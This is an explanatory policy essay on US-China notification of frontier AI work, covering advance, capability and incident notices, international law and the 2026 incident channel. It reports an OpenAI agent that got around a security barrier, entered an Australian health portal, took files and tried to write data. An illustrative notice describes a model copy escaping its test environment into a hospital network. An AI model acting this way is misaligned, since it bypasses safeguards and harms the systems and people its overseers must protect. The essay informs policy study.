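# Rival states' reluctance to notify each other of frontier AI work

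## What it means for rival states to notify each other of AI work

A notification between states is a message in which one government tells another that it is planning a specified activity, is carrying one out, or has had one go wrong. Governments have notified each other of missile launches and nuclear accidents, sometimes even when they were bitter enemies. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear what each side would tell the other. It is unclear whether either government would go further and announce its most advanced AI work before anything goes wrong.

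A government notified of a rival's AI work will use the notice both to protect itself and to compete. Suppose it learns that the rival's leading company will start training a much stronger model in March and expects to finish in May. It can use the time before the model is finished to repair its networks in case of accidents or attacks, and to ask what precautions the company has taken. It can also use the dates to decide how fast its own companies must move and where to direct its spies. The details that make the notice useful as a warning (what the system can do, and when it will be ready) are also valuable to a competitor, so a notice that leaves them out is safe to send but gives little warning.

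### Frontier models, training runs and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did a single job. The frontier moves quickly, so an agreement that defined frontier AI by a fixed level of ability might cover dozens of ordinary products a few years later.

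A developer makes such a model in a training run, a computation that produces a model or substantially improves one, usually over weeks or months on one or more large groups of chips. Compute is the amount of calculation the run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, takes the main lesson of the past decade to be that more compute builds better models. The relation is loose, because a clever developer can get more out of fewer chips. But compute is one of the few things an outsider can estimate about a model before it exists.

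A training run's total compute, in FLOP, is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, if a company trained a hypothetical model, Heron, for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of full speed, the total would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A rival that knows all but one of these quantities can work out the last. If it has already estimated the size of the data centre from satellite pictures, and a notice then gives it Heron's total compute and start date, it can also work out the finish date, even if the sender didn't mean to disclose it.

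### Three kinds of notice

An *advance notice* goes out before a training run or a deployment begins. It would name the activity, its timing and its scale, and perhaps the planned safeguards. Its purpose is to give the other side time to ask questions and prepare, and to keep it from reading something sinister into a sudden burst of activity. For Heron it might run:

> On 1 March a company in our territory will begin training a general-purpose model with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. We expect the run to end around 30 May.

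This notice reveals the most about timing but is the vaguest about danger, because in February not even Heron's developers know what it will be able to do.

A *capability notice* reports that a model has reached a specified level of ability. It goes out when tests show this, which may be during training, after it, or well into the model's use. It would contain test results and the limits on access, and its purpose is to let the other side defend itself against an ability that may soon be in many hands:

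> Tests on 20 June showed that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help. The company has not released it, but about 200 employees have access.

A fuller capability notice could follow the pattern of existing evaluations. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, so a government can often run such tests without notice from Beijing. For those models, a capability notice is useful only before release.

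An *incident notice* goes out after an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. It says what happened, whether it is still happening and how to stop it. It serves to limit the damage, and to keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the US-funded broadcaster VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Heron's notice for such a case:

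> At 04:10 UTC on 2 August a copy of the model left its test environment and entered a hospital network in your territory. Nobody ordered this. We have shut the copy down. The addresses it used are listed below.

Even this notice reveals Heron's existence to a government that had never heard of it, and the method of the break-in is evidence of what Heron can do. But the victim would probably have found out part of this from its own damaged network, and the notice contains nothing about the next model.

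### Where the idea of a duty to notify comes from

International law recognized a duty to warn long before frontier AI existed. The duty is part of customary law, the rules that bind states even without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters. Albania had given no warning, and the court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity".

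The fullest statement of the duty is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another country, including a low probability of disaster. They apply to private companies' projects as well as the state's own, and companies do most frontier AI work.

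Three of the articles roughly correspond to the three kinds of notice. Under article 8, the state where the activity will take place (the "state of origin") must notify any state likely to suffer from it, share the technical information behind its risk assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the work. The other state may demand consultations but has no veto. Article 12 has the two states exchange information while the activity goes on. Article 17 requires the state of origin to report an emergency without delay. The weakest match is between article 12 and capability notices, because the article calls for a continuing exchange and mentions no threshold. The commentary does recognise, though, that a safe activity can become dangerous after it has begun, as a sound reservoir can after an earthquake. This is somewhat similar to a model developing abilities that surprise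 its developers.

Under article 11, a state may also ask for a notification if it has reasonable grounds to fear a risk that nobody has reported to it, but it must document those grounds. A state downstream of a chemical works can do this easily, but a rival whose grounds come from intercepted messages would have to reveal what its intelligence services know.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to AI. Article 1 limits the draft to harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity, and the commentary adds that the activity must itself have a physical quality from which the harm flows. The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary or social policy. A training run produces heat and uses a great deal of power, but the harm people fear from it would come through networks and other people's choices. One could argue that the failure of a hospital's machines is a physical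 enough consequence, but I know of no ruling that settles the question.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead from the right to life in human rights law that a state must address threats from its territory to lives in other states, including threats from AI development. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes one way such harm could spread: faulty data or model outputs from one country enter the training of systems elsewhere, so even a well-regulated state remains exposed. These arguments support a duty to regulate, but a duty to tell a rival about a training run in advance would go further. The 2001 articles are still a draft. A United Nations report records that the Commission recommended a convention and that the General Assembly expressed its appreciation for the work.

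Under an exception in Article 14, the state of origin may withhold information "vital to the national security of the State of origin". The article similarly protects industrial secrets and intellectual property. In return, the state must cooperate in good faith and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances". The International Law Commission meant the exception to be narrow. According to its commentary, the state should still disclose, among other things, a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm.

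The exception is probably narrow when friendly neighbours argue over a factory, but between rivals in AI it could cover almost every useful line of a notice. Heron's compute, dates and test scores are trade secrets to the company and security secrets to its government, and the government holding them makes the first judgement about what is vital. The only check on that judgement is good faith, which rivals doubt in each other. Heron's advance notice would be reduced to a statement that some company is training a model that might help people break into computers. The exception restricts the incident notice less, because the commentary links it to articles 8, 12 and 13 (the last concerns information for the public) and does not list article 17, which contains the emergency duty.

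### Why the United States and China

The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The 80,000 Hours piece, written almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found a similar average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at as much as nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs.

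Some measures make the race look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. These findings are compatible with a lag of six or seven months. A percentage gap compares scores on one day, while a lag measures how long the follower takes to reach a score the leader already had. A model can also win at one task while trailing overall. All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders could test, so they are a poor guide to the unreleased work that notices would cover.

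With a lead this short, a date is worth keeping secret. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying of the American lead that "every month counts". The six-month wait in article 8 would use up nearly all of that lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still calling the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

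### Three positions

The first position is that a government should tell its rival nothing, because any notice reveals progress and the government has no guarantee of an honest notice in return. The second is that it should warn only of incidents, because silence about them hurts both sides and a warning reveals little about future models. The third is that it should give advance notice of the work itself, because a warning sent after the harm may come too late. Capability notices fit best with the third position, although supporters of the second might also favor notices limited to one dangerous skill.

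Their disagreement comes down to six points:

- how much a notice would give away that the rival's intelligence services do not already have;
- whether knowledge of a rival's progress calms a race or speeds it up;
- whether a warning after the event leaves enough time to act;
- whether a government could detect under-notification, meaning that its rival had sent no notice, a late one or an understated one when one was due;
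- whether the governments know enough to notify anyone, given that, as Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out, AI companies in neither country now supply the information a notice would need;
- whether agreements that rivals made about missiles and other visible hardware are any guide to software.

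## The case against notifying a rival

Opponents of any notification agree that it gives a rival information with no guarantee of honest information in return. Their other reasons differ because those in Washington are defending a lead and those in Beijing are trying to catch up.

### The leader's reasons

On 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would rather not integrate with China on AI because the United States was far ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. He was speaking of cooperation in general, and his government had agreed to the incident channel that week, so he presumably doesn't think every warning opens up American AI to China.

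*Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) found that experts measured the lead in months. A lead that short gives Trump a better reason for silence than the one he offered, because secrecy would matter less if the lead were as large as he says.

Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. He said they think of AI as "a winner-takes-all race". On this theory, the first developer to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a model able to do any intellectual task a person can, will have a system that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. A few weeks could then decide the race permanently, so a government would be foolish to give its rival even one. Mehta was describing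 the policymakers' reasoning and did not say he shared it.

Chris McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting dangerous models, and treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He thinks nobody could verify an agreement that constrained China's AI development, and that China would probably break it. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, and he wants the same rule for advanced AI.

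Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks said on Fox News, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right, a state that honestly notified a rival would reveal its own plans and could receive false information in return.

McGuire would accept a dialogue that covered only safety and left out export controls, and VOA reported that he told a panel talks could build some confidence between the two governments. His argument therefore counts against advance notice much more than against a warning about an accident. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI altogether. They start by observing that both countries are investing so heavily because AI could greatly amplify a state's power.

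The November summit in Shenzhen changed little. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but Washington had tightened its technology restrictions days earlier. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting named no specific safety mechanism.

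### The follower's reasons

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". Although a notice restricts nothing by itself, an official in Beijing could easily see a request for notices as a first step towards a cap on training runs, because a government that wants to cap its rival's runs must first know how many there are and how large they are.

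Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, traces this suspicion to the nuclear test bans. In 1963 the three powers behind the Limited Test Ban Treaty tried to bring China in before it had finished developing its bomb. By the time China signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45, and the treaty froze that difference. Chinese leaders concluded that the strong do as much testing as they need and then write rules for everyone else. Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a Chinese tradition of putting military buildup and secrecy ahead of reassuring other states, which he thinks China should now revise.

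A fellow of the China Institute of International Studies argued in Beijing Review (2012) that displaying its forces helps a strong country deter its enemies but shows a weak country's enemies where to attack. The article illustrates this with the story of Zhuge Liang, a minister in a classic Chinese novel, who saved an undefended fortress by making the enemy believe it was full of ambushes. Western scholars Oliker, Staerk and colleagues reach the same conclusion about nuclear arsenals in *Transparency, Ambiguity, and Prospects for New International Commitments in the Nuclear Realm*, writing that a weaker country gains "no advantage and every disadvantage" from revealing its weaknesses.

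Official policy still follows this line. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) reports that the Chinese government wants transparency about nuclear weapons to be voluntary, and considers openness about intentions and policies more important than openness about capabilities. If Beijing took the same approach to AI, it might tell Washington what a model was for, but would be unlikely to say how many chips the developer was using.

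Some in Beijing also doubt that the Cold War agreements served the weaker party. QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a reprinted American column, describes a meeting there where the columnist brought up how slowly nuclear coordination grew between the superpowers. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

An article in China-US Focus explains that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials tend to want trust before they cooperate. On this account, if an American proposes exchanging notices as a first step towards trust, Chinese officials are likely to want the trust first. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun sees a strong incentive for the two countries to work together, but expects little mutual transparency about strategic capabilities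 in the near term.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because hiding a missile helps it survive an attack, but keeping a slow AI programme secret does not make it faster. The two governments' arguments are also hard to reconcile. If openness helps the strong, Trump is giving up an advantage by refusing it, and if it helps whoever is behind, Beijing should be eager for it. Which government is right depends on what the notice contains.

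### What each line of a notice gives away

A full advance notice would list the developer, site, chips, total compute, start date and purpose. A capability notice would add test results.

Naming the developer helps a rival most when the developer is a military laboratory or a small company that nobody was watching, because the rival then knows whose engineers to recruit and whose email to break into. It helps little when the developer is OpenAI or Moonshot, since everybody knows what they are trying to build.

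If a notice names the site, a rival can point its satellites there and estimate the number of chips from the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. The location could also incriminate a Chinese developer. McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) recounts a White House claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If the claim is true, an honest notice of that run would have shown American officials a gap in their export controls.

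The type and number of chips matter for the same reason. A Chinese notice that listed only Chinese chips would be evidence of how good those chips had become, and one that listed American chips would prompt a search for whoever smuggled them. An American notice would reveal less, because some of this information is already public. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in written testimony in April that American data centres were reaching gigawatt scale and using hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

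A rival that knows a training run's total compute can tell how ambitious the run is. If it also has the model's test scores, it can tell how efficient the developer is. Suppose one company needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score and another needs 2 × 10^26. The first company would then know that the second's methods are two and a half times as efficient and therefore worth stealing.

The start date, as with Heron, gives away the finish date. Take a somewhat bigger illustrative run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each again capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of full speed (its utilisation). Together the chips perform

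100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and the run therefore takes

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

If the run starts on 1 March, it ends around 24 July.

In practice the rival would have to guess the utilisation. If it knew only that the figure lay between 30% and 50%, the run could last from 116 to 193 days and end between 25 June and 10 September. An 11-week window is still useful to a government planning its own companies' next move. The calculation does not give the release date, because developers keep refining and testing a model after the main run, and they sometimes stop a run early or restart it after a failure. A sender could also round the figures, which would make them somewhat less useful as a warning.

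The purpose is the easiest line of a notification to fill in and the hardest to check. A sender whose true purpose is "to automate the work of AI researchers" has a strong reason to write "general research" instead, because the truth would alarm any rival government and "general research" reveals nothing.

Test results are probably the part of a notification most valuable to a competitor. A company unsure whether a method works can learn from them that someone else has succeeded with it. Failures are useful too, because they show where the model is weak. If the model has found unknown flaws in common software, the notifying state's intelligence service may want to use them against the rival, which will start looking for those flaws as soon as it hears of the model.

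### What a rival could do with the information

The most obvious danger is that the rival speeds up. It could move chips from serving customers to training, or bring forward a training run of its own. Formal models of technology races give conflicting results on whether knowledge of a competitor's progress has this effect. A more specific worry is that spectacular American test results might persuade China's leaders that AGI matters more than they now think. Sullivan says they are less convinced of its importance than Americans are, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the state has directed computing power to specific applications.

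But a country needs chips to speed up, and China is short of them. McGuire estimates that it will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Heads of leading Chinese laboratories have publicly complained about the shortage, according to Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden. A company that can't get more chips can do little to speed up when it learns when its competitor will finish. McGuire's case for export controls therefore weakens the case for keeping dates secret. His strategy even depends on Beijing knowing something about American progress. He expects China to negotiate seriously once it believes the gap is wide and growing, and American test results would be good evidence of that.

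Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that an AI channel with China would probably "involve intellectual property theft". How much a notice would help a thief depends on what the thief wants to steal. Distillation, McGuire explains, takes hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and saves the copier a large part of the cost of training. A notice wouldn't help a company distil a model that is already on sale, or one that the company cannot query.

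To steal an unreleased model, a thief needs its weights, the numbers that training produces. The final weights exist only at the end of the run, so a spy could learn from the notice where to look and roughly when. Washington would also have to worry that a notice sent to a Chinese ministry could reach a company with its own reasons to use it. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this.

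The best-known argument about sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. It concerns a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. That state could dominate all the others if the project succeeds, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Either outcome would threaten a rival, so the rival would rather wreck the project than wait. It could begin by spying and covertly interfering with training runs, move on to overt cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally attack the data centres physically. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect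 it to deter states from bidding for dominance.

The notice of the 145-day run would be very useful to a saboteur because it would give him the address and almost five months to prepare. Knowing the timing alone would not let him do much damage, though. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a power cut on day 140 might set them back only a few hours. He would have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace or corrupt the model without anyone noticing, and for that he would need much more information than the notice contained.

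Nuclear history offers a partial precedent. Iran had already declared its Natanz enrichment plant to international inspectors when the Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges there around 2010. But an Iranian exile group had exposed the plant in 2002, before Iran declared it, so the attackers hardly needed the declaration to find it.

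Critics doubt that mutual sabotage would work as *Superintelligence Strategy* expects. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot watch each other's AI projects well enough. They could miss a breakthrough in methods, which requires no new buildings, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one.

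If Arnold is right, notices would matter more, and they could make an attack either more or less likely. A government that had overlooked a project might attack after learning of it, while one about to attack a harmless project out of fear might hold back if it believed the notice. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to be able to see more of each other's data centres, so anyone who uses their paper to argue for silence has to explain why an uninformed rival would be less dangerous than an informed one.

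### How much rivals already know

The main reply to these objections is that a notice would reveal little that a rival doesn't already know. Companies advertise their models and publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Satellites photograph data centres, and spies gather the rest. This reply is more convincing for some parts of a notice than for others.

| Line of the notice | Where a rival could learn it anyway | What the notice would add |
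|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company announcements, job advertisements | The name of a secret or military developer |
| Site | Satellite pictures, planning and power records | Which of several sites the run is using |
| Chips | Sales and customs records, informers | The exact type and number, above all of smuggled chips |
| Compute | Estimates from the site and the chips | A firm figure before the run begins |
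| Start date | Changes in power use, intercepted messages | An exact date, known in advance |
| Purpose | Company statements | Little, since nobody can check it |
| Test results | System cards, the rival's own tests | Results for models that outsiders cannot test |

Kimi K3 is a good example of how governments can assess a rival's model without being notified by the rival. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights less than two weeks later. By the end of July, McGuire reports, the American and British governments had tested it together and judged its cyber abilities to be about six months behind those of American models. The White House also claimed to know whose chips had trained it and in which country. It is unclear, however, how much of this Washington knew during the training run, when advance notice would have been useful.

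Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months, but this is weaker support because the lag depends on chips, skill and copying as well as on knowledge. A Chinese engineer might know exactly what an American model can do and still need seven months to match it. The lag does limit how long an ability stays exclusive, and so how long it is worth keeping secret.

A gap measured from public releases leaves out the time a model spends inside the company before release. If an American developer uses a model internally for two months and then releases it, and a Chinese developer matches it seven months after the release, the Chinese developer was nine months behind the best existing model, but outsiders can measure only seven of those months.

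Two American models from 2026 show how much can become known during that hidden period. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could break into computer systems, and Semafor, citing The New York Times, reported that the company had refused to give it to a Chinese think tank. The Chinese still learned a good deal about the model, though they could not test it themselves. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". In September the head of China's Ministry of State Security singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a danger to the country's infrastructure, according to the Associated Press.

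OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, saying on 7 August that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber ability (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). The rollout began nearly four weeks later, on 3 September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that it had restarted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on 28 August. The company had therefore publicly given a rough indication of the model's capability before release, and the start date of a major run soon after it began. It is hard to see why a government should treat such information as secret once a company has published it.

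But OpenAI chose what to publish and when. Neither announcement shows how long Astra had existed before August or how the company had been using it. A rival that waited to test the public version would also have underestimated the model, because that version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Both governments are also closing off the sources the reply relies on. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a de facto licensing regime in which American officials decide who may use the most capable models, and a move by China to keep its best models closed. Chinese researchers have long used American models through servers abroad, but the Chinese authorities recently told them to uninstall Anthropic's. If these trends continue, each side will have fewer of the other's models to examine, and a capability notice will reveal more in 2027 than it would have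 in 2025.

### Where a notice would add most

A notice would give a rival the most new information about a model that a developer uses internally and has kept secret, especially if the model is speeding up the developer's own research. Outsiders have no product to test, and the model may be helping to build its successor before they know it exists. A notice would add the least about a large American training run at a well-known data centre by a company that talks to the press.

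A state has the strongest reason to withhold the notices from which a rival would learn most. A secret government programme is the extreme case. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community wonder whether China's talk of practical applications is cover for "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Sullivan and most of the insiders the newspaper consulted doubt it. A truthful notice could settle the question, but a government hiding such a programme would not send one. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to every unreleased model.

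Governments and companies could use evidence they already hold to judge how much a notice would tell a rival. An intelligence service could compare its old estimates of when a rival's model would be ready, and how good it would be, with what later came out. If the estimates were usually right to within a few weeks, there is little reason to hide a start date.

American companies could run a similar test on their own past models by giving analysts everything that was public on the day a training run began and asking them to predict its size, finish date and test scores. They would then reveal a notice line by line to see how much each line improved the predictions. The companies would also need to disclose, at least to their own government, how long they used each model internally before release. A capability notice would reveal little if that period were two weeks, but six months would be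 almost as long as the American lead.

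## The case for warning only of incidents, and the channel agreed in 2026

A government can keep its training runs secret and still want to warn a rival that one of its AI systems has broken into the rival's hospital computers. Supporters of incident notices expect such a warning to reveal little about the sender's research. They also think it protects the sender, because a victim that hears nothing may conclude it is under attack.

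### Why the sender would want to warn

An accident in June 2026 looked much like an attack. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was collecting Australian medical data when a security barrier stopped it. The agent got around the barrier, entered the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI publicly apologised on 28 September.

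Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an American attack. If the agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's portal, investigators in Beijing would have found an American address, copied files and an attempt to alter data, as they would expect to after an American intelligence operation. Only people on the American side would have known that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Kyle Chan's example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital is more dangerous, because the victim may have to respond before it can investigate.

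A useful warning about such an accident can be short. It can leave out the model's compute, the training method and the date of the next run, which a competitor would like to know, because the victim does not need them to stop the intrusion.

Whether a warning serves the sender's own interest depends on how likely the victim is to trace the intrusion without help. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the victim has an 80% chance of tracing it, and that a victim who does has a 50% chance of treating it as an attack and retaliating. The sender then faces a 40% risk of retaliation if it stays silent. If a warning cuts that risk to 10%, the sender should warn as long as the information it would give away is worth less to it than 30% of the damage retaliation would do.

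If the victim has only a 15% chance of tracing the intrusion, silence carries a risk of 7.5%, and the sender is safer staying silent even if the notice would reveal nothing. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to report an accident only if it is conspicuous. The exception is an accident the sender cannot end alone. If a copy of a model is running on a server in another country, the sender needs the people who control that server to switch it off.

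Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" before they need it. They write for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that also works on communications systems for preventing wars. The habit would help because an alarming message is hard to judge when its sender has never sent a routine one. Even some opponents of wider notification, such as McGuire and Trump, can accept such a habit.

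### From Mythos to the September agreement

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, worried both the US and Chinese governments in the spring of 2026. Before Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, analysts said he and Xi shared fears about cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and AI-designed bioweapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." Keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists is a different task from reporting accidents. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society,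 later told CCTV that the two sides had also agreed in principle in May on an incident channel.

Relations were poor in other respects. Beijing had just stopped the American company Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings, which he thought might improve the atmosphere. Some in China also distrusted the invitation. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand.

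The incident channel became a concrete proposal on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a line of communication, well short of a treaty, and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency".

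Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Sun had recommended the same separation, but Beijing had long wanted to reopen those controls, so it was being asked to discuss safety without getting what it wanted most. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. The Chinese side did not publicly say whether it accepted Bessent's idea.

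It accepted within the week. Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). The White House announced the channel late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day.

### What the two governments wrote

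The White House published the American text in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published Beijing's list of results from the visit, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the wording on AI from the White House and China's State Council, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

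| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

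"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said on 26 September that it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry kept its own term. Three days later Trump ordered the American government to use "super intelligence". The difference probably matters little while both sides mean the same technology. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so in a dispute an official looking for an excuse could claim that an ordinary model's accident was no "SI incident".

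On 25 September, the channel had been promised but not yet set up. The White House wrote that the dialogue had been "established", but that the two countries had agreed to establish the channel. Beijing described both as still to be established.

The promise also took up only one sentence of the White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The same fact sheet specified how much American coal China would buy (at least 10 million metric tons in 2027 and the same again in 2028). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House had not defined an incident.

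No known agreement between the two governments requires either to announce a training run, report what a model can do or give notice of a release. Washington seems unlikely to accept such requirements soon. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A mutual duty to report training runs would not have to involve a global body, but he could plausibly object to it on these grounds.

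### Bessent's speech and the November dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had also agreed to set up a direct line for the governments to warn each other of serious incidents. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

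He also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest any American official has come to offering something like a capability notice, but it still falls short of one, because a laboratory can explain how it tests for hacking skill without revealing which models it is testing or how they scored. The exchange could still prepare governments for such notices, since a test score means little to a government that doesn't know how the test works.

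China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published two days after the speech, supported talks on misuse but called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

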